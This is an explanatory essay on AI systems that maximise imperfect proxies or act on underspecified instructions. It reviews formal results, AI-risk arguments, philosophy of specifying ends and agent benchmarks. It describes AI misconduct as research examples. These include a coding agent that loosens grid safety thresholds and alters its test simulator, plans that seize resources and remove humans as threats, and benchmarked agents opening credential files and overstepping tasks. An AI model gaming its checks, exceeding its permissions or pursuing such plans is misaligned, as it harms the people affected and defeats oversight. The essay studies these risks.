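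Neth doubts that anyone could carry it out. Adding different attributes to the objective at different times requires measuring all of them, and working out their sensitivities requires measuring the principal's utility as well. People use proxies because they can't measure these things. Neth suggests a more relaxed version, in which the principal lets the system maximise the best available proxy, stops it when things start getting worse, and tries a better proxy. The principal then only has to tell whether things are improving. Even that can be hard, because harm may arrive late or have some other cause. If the founder's best engineers resign a year after the system cut their training budget, she might blame the labour market.

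### How general is the result?

Neth also criticises the model itself. An objective that omits some attributes, which Neth calls a *subset proxy*, is only one kind of proxy. A proxy can also include everything the principal values but give those things the wrong weights, or measure something different that tends to correlate with what the principal wants, as step counts do with health.

The compactness condition is also too weak to show that maximising a proxy does harm in a given case, because Theorem 2 requires the lower bounds to be low enough, and they may not be. For example, a website that starts with 2 on all four attributes scores 8, and maximising ad revenue alone raises its score to 10. The condition is too strong as well, because it excludes every utility function that has a minimum, even though a principal with such a function can still lose by maximising a proxy.

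Neth prefers a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds if some unmentioned attribute is now above its lower bound and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the present. Theorem 1 then implies that maximising the proxy will eventually leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. In the website example, the best possible total with one attribute at zero is about 17.3, so any website that already scores more than this and has an unmentioned attribute above zero meets Actual Balance. By the same reasoning, "grow this company" is a riskier instruction for a well-run firm than for one close to bankruptcy, where almost any change would help.

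Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study the proxies that Neth found missing. In one of their models, the system cares about every attribute that people care about, but may trade them off at different rates than people do. They prove that such a proxy can push people's value down to a given level or below exactly when some state on the efficient frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls, is that bad. In their example, a system that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it sacrifices satisfaction completely and serves as many meals as it can.

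The same thing can happen to the website. If the system weighs ad revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the other attributes, it settles at about 10 on revenue and 0.1 on each of the rest, for a total of 10.3. That is 0.3 points more than the designer would get by mentioning revenue alone. So listing everything that matters is not enough without specifying how to trade one thing off against another, which instructions often leave open. The foundation that wants to cure sickle-cell disease, for example, might care about patients in both Boston and rural Nigeria without having said how to weigh one group against the other.

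### One wrong value in four

Cross and colleagues also consider a simpler test, in which engineers compare a system's values with people's values across N possible states, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and accept the system if the two differ in at most a share β of those states. A proxy is *catastrophic* if maximising it with ever greater power drives people's expected value to the lowest possible level, whatever method the system uses. If people don't regard any state as perfect, and don't value all states equally, then a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever β ≥ 1/N, which means whenever the test allows an error in even one state.

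The paper works this out for a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which gives four states:

| Switches | What happens | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both straight | Both trains continue | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | A delay | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | A longer delay | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn | A crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system assigns the correct value to three of the four states but still crashes the trains. With twenty switches there would be about a million states, and a single error among them could have the same result. A maximiser chooses the state it values most highly, so if it wrongly values a bad state above all the others, it will choose that state however accurate its other values are.

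The result is worse in a continuous world, where a catastrophic proxy always exists, however small the share of errors and the permitted differences. One such proxy is people's true values with a very thin spike added at the worst possible state.

A more hopeful result applies to principals who are easy to please. If a principal considers m of the N states perfect and assigns at least three different values overall, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least m + 1 states. It has to misjudge every perfect state, because otherwise the system might settle on one of them. If 500,000 of a million outcomes would suit the principal perfectly, the proxy would have to be wrong about at least 500,001. Indifference on open points therefore protects the principal, but not other people who care about those points.

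All of these proofs show that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say they haven't shown that such proxies are likely. The spike in their proof would be an unnatural result of training, and they expect the most natural proxies to suit people well if the test is demanding. Estimating the danger would require estimating how probable each proxy is.

### A plan drawn at random

In a well-known argument, Rob Bensinger tries to supply this missing probability by counting plans instead of proxies. His essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He asks the reader to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length. We know only that the plan would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal, such as building a fast computer emulation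 of a human brain. Bensinger claims that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

Bensinger argues that a goal this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. He adds that a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps to collect resources and remove threats, whatever its goal. Human bodies and the food, water and air people need are resources, and people are a potential threat because they could build a rival system. On this view, the danger comes from the task and doesn't depend on ill will in whoever carries it out. Bensinger concedes that some successful plans would be harmless, but thinks the vast majority would not be.

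Such plans are not permitted, because they break the prohibition on killing. But his reasons apply to many permitted plans. Buying up land, hiring every specialist in a field and undercutting every competitor would also help with a wide range of ambitious ends, and a plan can do much of this without breaking any widely shared prohibition.

### Where do the plans come from?

One objection is that nobody picks plans at random, with each equally likely. We can't judge how likely a system is to choose a lethal plan by counting the lethal plans unless we also know how it chooses. Even if 999,000 of a million ways to cure sickle-cell disease were lethal, a system that based its plans on how medical researchers usually work might almost never pick a lethal one.

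But the objection doesn't settle the matter, because the argument is about plans that succeed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a successful plan is lethal are

(odds that a plan is lethal) × (success rate of lethal plans ÷ success rate of other plans)

Suppose one in 10,000 plans from a cautious source is lethal. For a modest goal, lethal plans might succeed 90 percent of the time and other plans 50 percent, so about one successful plan in 5,600 is lethal. For an extremely ambitious goal, lethal plans might succeed one time in a hundred and other plans one time in ten million, so about ten in every eleven successful plans are lethal, although the source is equally cautious in both cases. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the example shows that two people can agree about where plans come from and still disagree about the danger, if one of them thinks drastic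 plans have a much greater advantage on hard problems.

Bensinger answers the objection by arguing that AI systems won't keep drawing plans from a human source. He says most ways of imitating people successfully, at the level such ambitious goals require, don't involve building anything like a person, just as a good model of the weather need not resemble a cloud. He thinks human plans seem safe to us because most of them are weak and because human brains produce them. In a note, he adds that neither random plans nor the plans of brilliant humans are a particularly good approximation of what machine learning produces. This is a large concession, because the argument depends on which of the two is closer.

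*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a model in which random behaviour is safe but competent pursuit of a random objective is catastrophic. A robot that behaves at random falls over and lies on the floor. A highly capable robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, and the result will probably look nothing like the world people want. The paper gives a similar example of a coding agent at an electricity company. If the agent changed code at random, it would struggle to get even one change accepted. If it skilfully minimised the number of recorded outages, it might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, alter the simulator that tests its code, and put the whole grid at risk of a blackout.

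They also prove a lower bound on how much the designer would have to tell such a system to make its objective safe:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about any one outcome. D grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because many safe outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

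Marklund and colleagues consider the requirement prohibitive. They suggest a single outcome might take terabytes to describe, and the list might need millions or billions of entries. But identifying a safe outcome takes much less information than describing it in full, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and optimising an arbitrary objective gives a value close to 0.001, so D is about 4 bits. With a list of a million entries, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte. This is only a lower bound, so the real requirement could be far greater, but the theorem doesn't show that it is. The basic version of the theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, although the paper relaxes this for groups of similar outcomes.

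Language models are a less clear case, because developers usually deploy them with fixed parameters after training. Marklund and colleagues observe that such a system doesn't explicitly optimise an objective while it works. It might still behave as though it did, and they leave the question of when that happens to future research.

### Stopping short of the maximum

Every result so far depends on a system that optimises its objective as far as it can, so one remedy is to have it optimise less. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can work in a model where the system starts from a harmless *base policy* and incurs a penalty for moving away from it. Even if the designer conveys very little about what people want, some combination of objective and degree of optimisation does better on average than the base policy, as long as some of the harmless policies are better than others. Developers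 do something similar when they train language models by trial and error but keep them close to the original model.

Cross and colleagues recommend another design, the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Instead of the best plan, it picks one at random from the top fraction q of plans. For this it needs a *base distribution*, which gives each plan π a probability P_base(π). This might be the probability that a competent professional would propose the plan. The quantilizer ranks plans by their score on the objective and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q. Call this set T. It then draws a plan from T in proportion to the base probabilities:

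P(π) = P_base(π)/q if π is in T, and 0 otherwise

Let "bad" be any set of plans that people would regret. The chance that the quantilizer picks one is

P(bad) = P_base(bad and in T)/q ≤ P_base(bad)/q

The last step holds because the bad plans in T can't have more probability than all the bad plans together. If one plan in 10,000 from the base distribution is bad and q is 0.01, the chance of choosing a bad plan is at most 0.0001/0.01, or one in a hundred. It is that high only if every bad plan scores high enough to enter T. A maximiser has no such limit, because it will choose a bad plan every time if that plan has the top score.

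This bound suits instructions with many open points mainly because nobody has to say in advance which plans are bad. It holds for harms that neither the principal nor the engineers thought of, provided that those harms are rare in the base distribution. It even holds for the thin spike in the continuous model, if plans drawn from the base distribution seldom land there.

A one-in-a-hundred risk of catastrophe is still high, and over a hundred independent jobs the chance of at least one bad plan could reach 63 percent. Raising q to 0.5 would cut the risk on each job to one in 5,000, but the system would then do little more than pick an ordinary plan from the upper half.

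### Penalising side effects

Another approach lets the system maximise but penalises it for changing anything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study the ideal case, in which the system keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly where it was. Any gain on the objective is then a real gain for the principal, provided that the objective values the mentioned attributes correctly. If a website starts at 2 on every attribute, the system can raise ad revenue to √88 ≈ 9.4 and leave the rest at 2, for a total of 15.4, compared with 10 for an unrestricted maximiser. But if the website has already used its whole budget, the system can't raise ad revenue without reducing other attributes, so it does nothing.

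In practice, designers can't give the system a list of the attributes they left unmentioned, because if they had such a list, they could have mentioned them. Researchers have therefore tried to penalise change in general. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty depends on how far the likely state of the world differs from what it would have been if the system had never existed. Others have tried to learn a suitable penalty from demonstrations. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect such penalties to remain hard to implement reliably.

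A cure for a disease also shows why a general penalty is awkward. If the foundation's system succeeds, thousands of people will live decades longer, hospitals will need fewer beds for pain crises, and families will move, work and have children they would not otherwise have had. These are enormous changes compared with a world in which the system never existed. To exempt them, the penalty has to distinguish intended effects from side effects, and "cure this disease" doesn't define that distinction.

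### Ambitious ends and the choice of a base

Quantilizers have a similar difficulty with ambition, and the same inequality shows how serious it is. The derivation works for any set of plans, so it also applies to the successful ones:

P(success) ≤ P_base(success)/q

Suppose one plan in a billion from the base distribution would cure sickle-cell disease everywhere. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer finds such a plan at most one time in ten million. To have a good chance, it would need a q of around one in a billion. The limit on the probability of a bad plan would then be 0.0001 divided by a billionth, or 100,000, which rules nothing out because a probability is never more than 1. The guarantee is useful only for ends that the base distribution achieves much more often than it causes disasters. These probably include improving a clinic's appointment system but not ends that no human organisation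 has ever achieved, which are the ones for which people most want powerful systems.

A cautious system still has to choose among the plans that remain, and a quantilizer picks each one with a probability proportional to its probability in the base distribution. Suppose the foundation's system scores plans by the number of patients who stop having crises, and several kinds of plan reach the top 1 percent. If plans built around specialist hospitals hold nine tenths of the base probability in that group, the system will choose one of them nine times out of ten. It might do so only because companies and universities in rich countries wrote most of the plans the engineers used to estimate the distribution. If the engineers used plans from African health ministries instead, the system might usually choose newborn testing and hydroxyurea, even with the same instruction and prohibitions.

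## Does the person giving the instruction have an answer?

If the foundation already had a view on whether to choose specialist hospitals or newborn testing, the system could try to find out that view and would not need a base distribution. But the foundation may have no view because it never considered the question.

Suppose the founder who asked for growth could get it fastest by selling 60 percent of her company to an investment fund, which could then overrule her. If she turned down a similar offer last year because she can't stand having a boss, she has an *unstated preference*, meaning she has a view on the open point but left it out of her instruction. If she has never thought about outside owners, her preference is *unformed*.

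The system can be right or wrong about a preference she has but hasn't stated. If it sells the shares, it has misread her, and last year's emails would show the mistake. But if she hasn't formed a preference, there is none to misread, and whoever decides is choosing rather than interpreting, even if they call it a guess about what she wants.

Many cases are mixed. The founder may have no view on investors in general but be certain that she would never sell to the rival who once sued her. It can also be hard to tell whether someone had an answer before being asked, because people often answer on the spot either way. If she welcomes investors when the person asking mentions faster growth, but rejects them when the person mentions losing control, she probably had no answer beforehand.

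### Making a vague end definite

In philosophers' standard model of reasoning about what to do, a person has an end and works out which means would achieve it. According to Metapsychology's *Varieties of Practical Reasoning*, a review of a collection of essays on the subject, the most common objection is that this model treats the end as fixed. The review names Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins among those who put the objection well. The title of Kolnai's paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends", contradicts Aristotle's claim that deliberation is of means.

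Millgram's *Specificationism* (2008) gives an example of a goal too vague to act on. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor invested about half a billion francs in a transport system called Aramis. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and read the newspaper until the vehicle arrived, without changing vehicles or stopping along the way. A commuter might say that France should build it, but Millgram asks, "build what?" Nobody could ask suppliers to bid on a part until somebody had designed the system, and designing it meant working out the rest of what to want.

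A more ordinary case is someone who wants a good holiday but hasn't decided whether that means a quiet week or a week of museums and crowds. Until she decides, she can't say whether a train to the mountains is better than a flight to Naples, even if she knows exactly what each trip would be like.

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds two ideas in Aristotle's phrase "toward the end". One is a means that causes a settled result, as a cloak keeps out the cold or a drug relieves pain. The other is a *constituent* of the end, something whose existence already counts as achieving the end in part or in full. Walking in the mountains, for example, is part of a good holiday rather than a cause of one. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle thinks discovering and specifying the end takes practical wisdom and is partly an intellectual problem.

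Trying out a specification can change what a person wants. Suppose the traveller settles on the mountains, looks at the huts and discovers she would share a dormitory with twenty strangers. She realises she cares about privacy more than the view, and starts planning again, this time for a quiet week in a room of her own. Before she saw the dormitory, she might not have listed privacy as something she wanted from a holiday.

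In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Richardson (1994) defines specification as a relation between two ends or between two norms. He distinguishes it from finding means and from deducing a conclusion from a rule. Deduction would require the starting end to apply strictly to every possible act, so "grow the company" would mean doing whatever increased growth. Richardson argues that people's starting ends need not be this strict, so the founder can move from "grow the company" to "grow the company while I keep control" without contradicting herself.

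Richardson himself states the main objection. A critic can accept that people deliberate about their ends but deny that they can rationally change an end by deliberating. One means is better than another if it achieves the end more fully. But keeping control and bringing in a fund are both ways of making "grow" definite, and "grow" gives no reason to prefer either, so it looks as if the founder simply picks one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes the thesis that taking suitable means to one's ends may be all there is to practical rationality, and the objection is natural for anyone who holds it.

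He answers that a specification can fit a person's other ends well or badly, and his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, argues that it is rational to specify ends by this fit. Suppose the founder also wants to keep the factory in her home town and leave the firm to her daughter. Keeping control helps with both, while selling to the fund endangers them. Her other ends give her a reason to prefer the specification that keeps her in control, which the word "grow" didn't.

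This is a reply to the claim that all specifications are equally arbitrary, but there may still be no single best one. The founder might also want to match what the big firms pay their staff, which would be easier with the fund's money. She can also make her ends consistent either by refusing the sale or by giving up the idea that her daughter will run the firm. A system that specified the end for her would have to decide which of her other ends to hold fixed.

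### How people brief others for long work

Richardson also considers the practical doubt that, outside philosophy, people don't bother to deliberate about their ultimate ends. Most delegated work has more modest ends, and there is some evidence about how far people have worked out what they want in those cases.

Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a project that would take a few months. The researchers recruited ten men and six women from their own institution, Google DeepMind. The participants were software engineers, researchers and designers aged 28 to 46, all with extensive experience of AI tools that work for long stretches. Each participant spent five minutes thinking of projects, then 20 minutes briefing a new human colleague and 20 minutes briefing an AI system on the same project. The researchers described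 the AI as competent and based on the latest models, which then included GPT-5. They varied the order of the two briefings and interviewed everyone afterwards.

Briefs for AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for humans. Participants gave human colleagues a goal and room to explore, but gave the AI templates, lists of outputs, approved sources and compulsory check-ins. The paper compares the first approach to handing over a compass and the second to laying railway tracks. One participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose Postgres, a sophisticated system that would be very hard to maintain, while a colleague would know to pick something simpler. He already wanted easy maintenance but had left it unstated, so a longer brief could have included it.

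The same participant expected a human colleague to work out requirements that were "unspoken and probably unexplored". A longer brief helps with the unspoken requirements, but people can't write down what they haven't explored. Another participant observed that people often don't have a clear idea of what they want when a project starts. Some briefs contained open questions, such as whether the product should be a mobile application. One woman felt intimidated by the finality of her list of instructions to the AI, so she added points where it had to get her approval.

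Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI system should produce a rough draft early, so that users can recognise what they want. They cite research on crowdsourcing, in which people hand out tasks to many online workers. Those people often start with a vague idea of what they need and revise their instructions after seeing the workers' failed attempts, much as the traveller did when she saw the dormitory. Users can also fixate on the first draft, so Petridis and colleagues suggest that the AI point out alternatives.

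Nobody carried out the briefs, so the study is evidence of what people believe an AI needs to be told. Newer models may need less instruction. The participants were also a small group of heavy AI users at one technology company. They told the researchers that their briefs felt complete, which is hard to reconcile with the remark about lacking a clear picture, unless people don't notice most of the gaps they leave.

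### Options that no ranking settles

Thinking harder might not produce a ranking either. When someone has studied two options and finds neither better, people usually conclude that the options are equally good or that she hasn't finished thinking. Chang (2002) argues for another possibility in *The Possibility of Parity*.

She starts from a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems the better career. The *small-improvement argument*, which Ronald de Sousa introduced, then goes as follows:

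1. The legal career, A, is neither better nor worse than the philosophical career, B.
2. The same legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary, A+, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good.

The last step follows because, if A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. If two jars hold the same number of coins, adding one coin to the first gives it more than the second. An extra $1,000 doesn't seem to make the legal career better than the alternative.

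Many philosophers conclude that the careers are incomparable, but Chang disagrees. In her second argument, she supposes that Mozart and Michelangelo are another such pair, so that neither is more creative than the other and they aren't equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, and ends with a very bad sculptor she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, since he is more creative. If such a small change can't make a comparable pair incomparable, then Mozart is also comparable with every other sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Mozart and Michelangelo must then stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being *on a par*.

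This is a problem for any system that scores plans with a single number, as the formal models do. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If A and B have the same score, even the smallest improvement to A gives it a higher score than B, which contradicts step 3. Chang makes the same point about decision theory in general and doubts that standard utility functions can represent such preferences.

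An engineer could get closer by allowing a range of weights. Suppose that selling to the fund scores 8 for growth and 2 for independence, while staying private scores 3 and 7. If growth can have any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to independence, the totals are:

| Weight on growth | Sell to the fund | Sell on slightly better terms (growth 8.1) | Stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.44 | 5.4 |
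| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.05 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.66 | 4.6 |

The better terms improve the sale at every weight, but the improved sale still doesn't beat staying private at every weight. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, although Chang thinks partial rankings like this one still leave out some attitudes a rational person can have. The system has to do something, so in practice it or somebody else must pick a weight.

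### Unknown, vague or on a par?

Some of Chang's opponents think that one option is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and that we just don't know which. She replies with the example of someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A more fragrant jasmine would taste better to her than the first cup of jasmine, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about her own taste she could be missing.

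This reply is weaker for careers, where people have less authority over the answer, and Chang admits that a sceptic could accept it only for drinks. She adds a case in which a hiring committee studies two philosophers' work closely, consults experts around the world and concludes that neither has shown more talent than the other. The committee has positive evidence for its conclusion, so anyone who calls it a mistake should explain why careful people keep making it.

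John Broome has suggested instead that "better than" is vague, so that hard cases are borderline cases. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, similarly objects that the argument about the sculptors exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". Arguments of that form can prove almost anything, including that a man with no hair isn't bald, since removing one hair never seems to make a man bald.

In a later chapter, *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang replies that an arbitrary ruling can settle a vague case but not a hard one. If everyone agrees to call a man bald when he has fewer than a thousand hairs, nothing remains to be settled about whether he is bald. But if a careers adviser rules that the legal career counts as better, the person choosing can still sensibly ask how the two careers compare.

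Philosophers haven't settled this dispute, and it affects what a system could find. If the founder's best option is merely unknown, more investigation might reveal it, and a capable system might be better at investigating than she is. If her options are on a par, or the comparison is vague, investigation won't produce an answer. Chang believes a choice between options on a par can still be justified, but her 2002 paper doesn't explain how.

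### What would she want after reflection?

Another way to find a single answer is to ask for the founder's *idealised preference*, meaning what she would want if she had all the relevant facts, made no errors and had plenty of time to think. Even where she hasn't formed a preference, there would then be one to predict. This works for some gaps. If the fund has replaced the founder of every company it bought, learning this might settle her view.

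Reflection won't work for every gap. The coffee drinker already knows everything relevant and still has no ranking. Reflection can also produce more than one ranking. Suppose the founder is drawn to three aims: doubling the company in three years, keeping control of it and avoiding large debts. Doubling takes money that has to come from lenders or new owners, so she can have any two of the three but not all. If she considers the aims one at a time and adopts each one that is compatible with those she has already adopted, she will reject whichever she considers last.

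| Aims she considers first | Aim she gives up | What she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling and control | Avoiding debt | Borrow heavily |
| Doubling and avoiding debt | Control | Sell to the fund |
| Control and avoiding debt | Doubling | Grow slowly |

Each of the three decisions results from two of the six possible orders. All three are coherent, and the founder reaches each without an error of fact or logic. Anyone predicting "what she would want after reflection" would have to choose where her reflection starts.

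Even an ideal thinker who weighed all three aims together would need to know how much each matters to her compared with the others. If she already knows, she had a preference and just hadn't stated it. If she doesn't, she has to decide, and the order in which she considers things could affect that decision too.

Idealised preferences can still rule out some plans, much as a prohibition does, even when they don't determine a choice among the rest. If she would end up refusing to sell to the rival who sued her whatever order she reflected in, the system can rule him out without knowing which order she would follow.

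### The founder and the fund

Suppose the fund's offer expires on Friday, and the founder has never considered whether the company may give up its independence to grow. If the system accepts, it makes that decision for her, but letting the offer lapse is also a decision, because the company will grow more slowly. She can look for another investor next year but probably couldn't buy back control from the fund, so the system has a reason to wait and give her time to form a view. Waiting could still lose the company money if no later offer is as good.

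Her approval afterwards wouldn't show that the system had discovered a preference she already had if she would have approved of either result. A year after the sale, she might be delighted with the size of the company and insist that she had always wanted this. If the system had refused, she might be equally pleased with her freedom.

The founder may well form her view by talking it over with others. Richardson extends his account to deliberation between people and points out that much actual deliberation happens that way. She might talk to her family, her staff and the fund, and each would draw her attention to something different. A system that shows her three growth plans and a chart of projected sales would influence her view too.

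The decision might also never come up as a single choice. Suppose the system sells 2 percent of the shares at a time, each time to pay for something the company can use. After 25 sales, she owns half. She would lose her formal majority on an exact date, but her practical freedom would probably shrink gradually as the other owners became harder to ignore.

Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a puzzle by Warren Quinn in connection with what they call *vague projects*, which people complete at no definite point. In the puzzle, a man takes money for each tiny increase in an electric current through his body. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so every step looks worthwhile, but he ends up in so much pain that he would return all the money to be rid of it. A system that compared each sale of shares only with not making that sale could leave the founder in a similar position.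 To avoid this, someone has to consider, before the sales begin, how much independence she wants to keep.

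## Can the system find the answer by inferring or asking?

If the founder has a view that she left out of her instruction, the system can try to infer it from her emails, her past decisions and the way she worded the instruction, or it can ask her. Either way, it treats "grow this company" as incomplete evidence of what she wants.

### The instruction as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a formal model of this in 2016, now usually called an *assistance game*. The players are a person and a machine. Both score when the person's preferences are satisfied, but only the person knows those preferences. The machine starts by assigning a probability to each possible set of preferences, then revises these probabilities based on what the person does and says. Because its score depends on preferences it is uncertain about, it has a reason to observe, ask questions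 and accept correction.

If θ stands for one possible set of preferences, the revision follows Bayes' rule:

P(θ | instruction) ∝ P(instruction | θ) × P(θ)

Suppose the system starts with a 60 percent probability that the founder wants to keep all her staff and a 40 percent probability that she would accept layoffs. It also assumes that 40 percent of founders who want to keep their staff would say only "grow this company", without mentioning staff, compared with 80 percent of founders who would accept layoffs. If she says only "grow this company", the probability that she wants to keep everyone falls to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.32), or about 43 percent, because the system treats her silence about staff as evidence that she would accept layoffs.

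If the system assumed instead that hardly anyone thinks to mention staff, it would learn almost nothing from her silence, and the figure would stay close to 60 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on what the system assumes about how people leave things out. The professionals whom Petridis and colleagues studied felt that their briefs were complete, which suggests that silence is often weak evidence.

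*Inverse reward design*, which the same research group introduced in 2017, applies this idea to a written objective. A designer writes an objective with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but poor evidence for others. In the standard example, a robot designed to cross grass and dirt comes to a field of lava. If it takes its objective literally, it may walk straight across. If it treats the objective as evidence, it finds that designers with many different preferences would have written the same objective, and that some of those preferences rate lava as terrible, so a cautious robot goes around.

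The founder was probably thinking of more salespeople and more advertising. Her instruction is good evidence that she would welcome those, but it gives very little evidence about whether she would want to buy her largest competitor. A system that avoided everything she hadn't pictured would be safe but would miss most of the new ways to grow a company or cure a disease. To use them, it has to reduce its uncertainty about whether they would be welcome, and asking is often the quickest way to do that.

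### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose an instruction has two possible readings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Acting on the wrong one costs the founder 100, and a question costs her 5 in the same units. If the system acts on the likelier reading, the expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30. A question that settles the matter avoids that loss for 5, so the system should ask. More generally, let p be the probability of the likelier reading, L the loss from a mistake and c the cost of a question. Then the system should ask if

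(1 − p) × L > c

With these values, the system should ask unless it is at least 95 percent sure. Pu and colleagues state much the same rule in words. The drawbacks of asking that they count include the interruption, the wait for a reply and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much, but they leave the full calculation to future work.

Now suppose the job contains a thousand small choices. The odds are the same for each, but a mistake loses only 1. The expected loss on each choice is 0.3, which is less than the 5 lost by asking. Asking about all of them would lose 5,000 to avoid an expected loss of 300. The system should therefore guess every time, even though the total expected loss is ten times the loss that justified a question before.

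It can do better if the choices have something in common. If all thousand depend on whether the founder prefers local suppliers to cheap ones, one question settles them all for 5. If the choices are unrelated, no single question can settle them. A system that considers only one choice at a time will miss the general question. For example, it might sell the founder's shares 2 percent at a time and never ask how much independence she wants to keep.

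The rule also depends on numbers the system has to estimate. If the more likely reading has a probability of 0.7 but the system puts it at 0.97, it calculates an expected loss of 3 and goes ahead without asking. And if L includes only the founder's losses, the system has no reason to ask about a plan that would cause large losses for her employees but none for her.

### Agents notice a missing goal more often than a missing rule

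AM-Bench (Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents on tasks whose goals, context or constraints are unclear or missing, and it also records when the agents ask questions. The tasks include scheduling meetings, compiling sales reports and setting permissions on shared folders. Every model attempted the complete version of each task and its six incomplete versions three times in each harness.

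Software checked whether the agent finished the job and whether it obeyed the rules in the complete version, including any it had not received. The table gives percentages of runs. The last column is the researchers' estimate of how many would have passed both checks if someone had answered the agents' questions.

| Version | Finished | Obeyed the rules | Both | Asked a question | Both, if answered |
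|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal unclear | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context unclear | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Constraints unclear | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Gaps in the goal mostly kept agents from finishing, while gaps in the constraints mostly led them to break rules. The agents asked most often when they had no goal and least often when a rule was missing. This is probably because an agent can tell when it has no goal, whereas a job with a missing rule looks complete.

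Agents that stopped before finishing did not always ask for help. When given no goal, the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness stopped early without breaking a rule in 112 runs, and it asked a question in only 55 of them. When context was unclear or missing, agents often seem to have searched for the answer themselves. They used about 62 percent more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than on fully specified tasks and still did much worse.

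Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests, so Huang and colleagues estimated how the agents would have scored with answers. For each run in which an agent asked something, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. An agent that asked in every run would therefore score as well as it did with complete instructions, which is 76.5 percent on average. The estimate for missing constraints is only 3.2 percent, mainly because the agents hardly ever asked.

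Even these estimates may be too high, because they assume that the user responds to any question by supplying all the missing information, and they don't account for rules the agent broke before it asked.

The compliance figure of 4.7 percent also requires careful interpretation. In one scheduling task, the complete version prohibits the agent from opening certain protected files, and the tool descriptions warn that the files expose credentials. The version with missing constraints omits the ban and the warnings, and includes the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opened the files was following its instructions, and many human assistants would have done the same.

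The versions with unclear constraints are a fairer test of judgment. In the scheduling task, a general ban on secret material still applied, but the tool descriptions presented the protected files as useful for the final submission. Agents obeyed the rules in 46.6 percent of runs with unclear constraints.

### Do agents weigh the cost of a mistake?

The rule for asking depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* comes close to testing the two separately. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench (July 2026), has 69 families of tasks in running software, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Each family has 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings combine four levels of clarity about the action, four about its target and two levels of potential damage. The software environment and the correct action stay the same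 within each family.

Five combinations of model and harness carried out these instructions without asking for approval at each step. In 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. The range is 27.0 to 46.3 percent when runs in which they didn't act are included.

How agents compare depends on whether we count all runs or only those in which the agent acted. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness and DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness both overstepped in about 56 percent of the runs in which they acted. But DeepSeek acted in 83 percent of its runs and Haiku in about 48 percent, so DeepSeek overstepped in 46.3 percent of all its runs, compared with 27.0 percent for Haiku. DeepSeek also did the right thing and nothing more in 36.8 percent of its runs, compared with 21.4 percent for Haiku, so an owner who chose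 Haiku to reduce overstepping would also get less work done.

Agents acted less and asked more as the target became less clear, but not enough. When they acted on the least clear targets, only 8.6 percent of runs were correct and within bounds, compared with 67.9 percent when the instruction named a single target.

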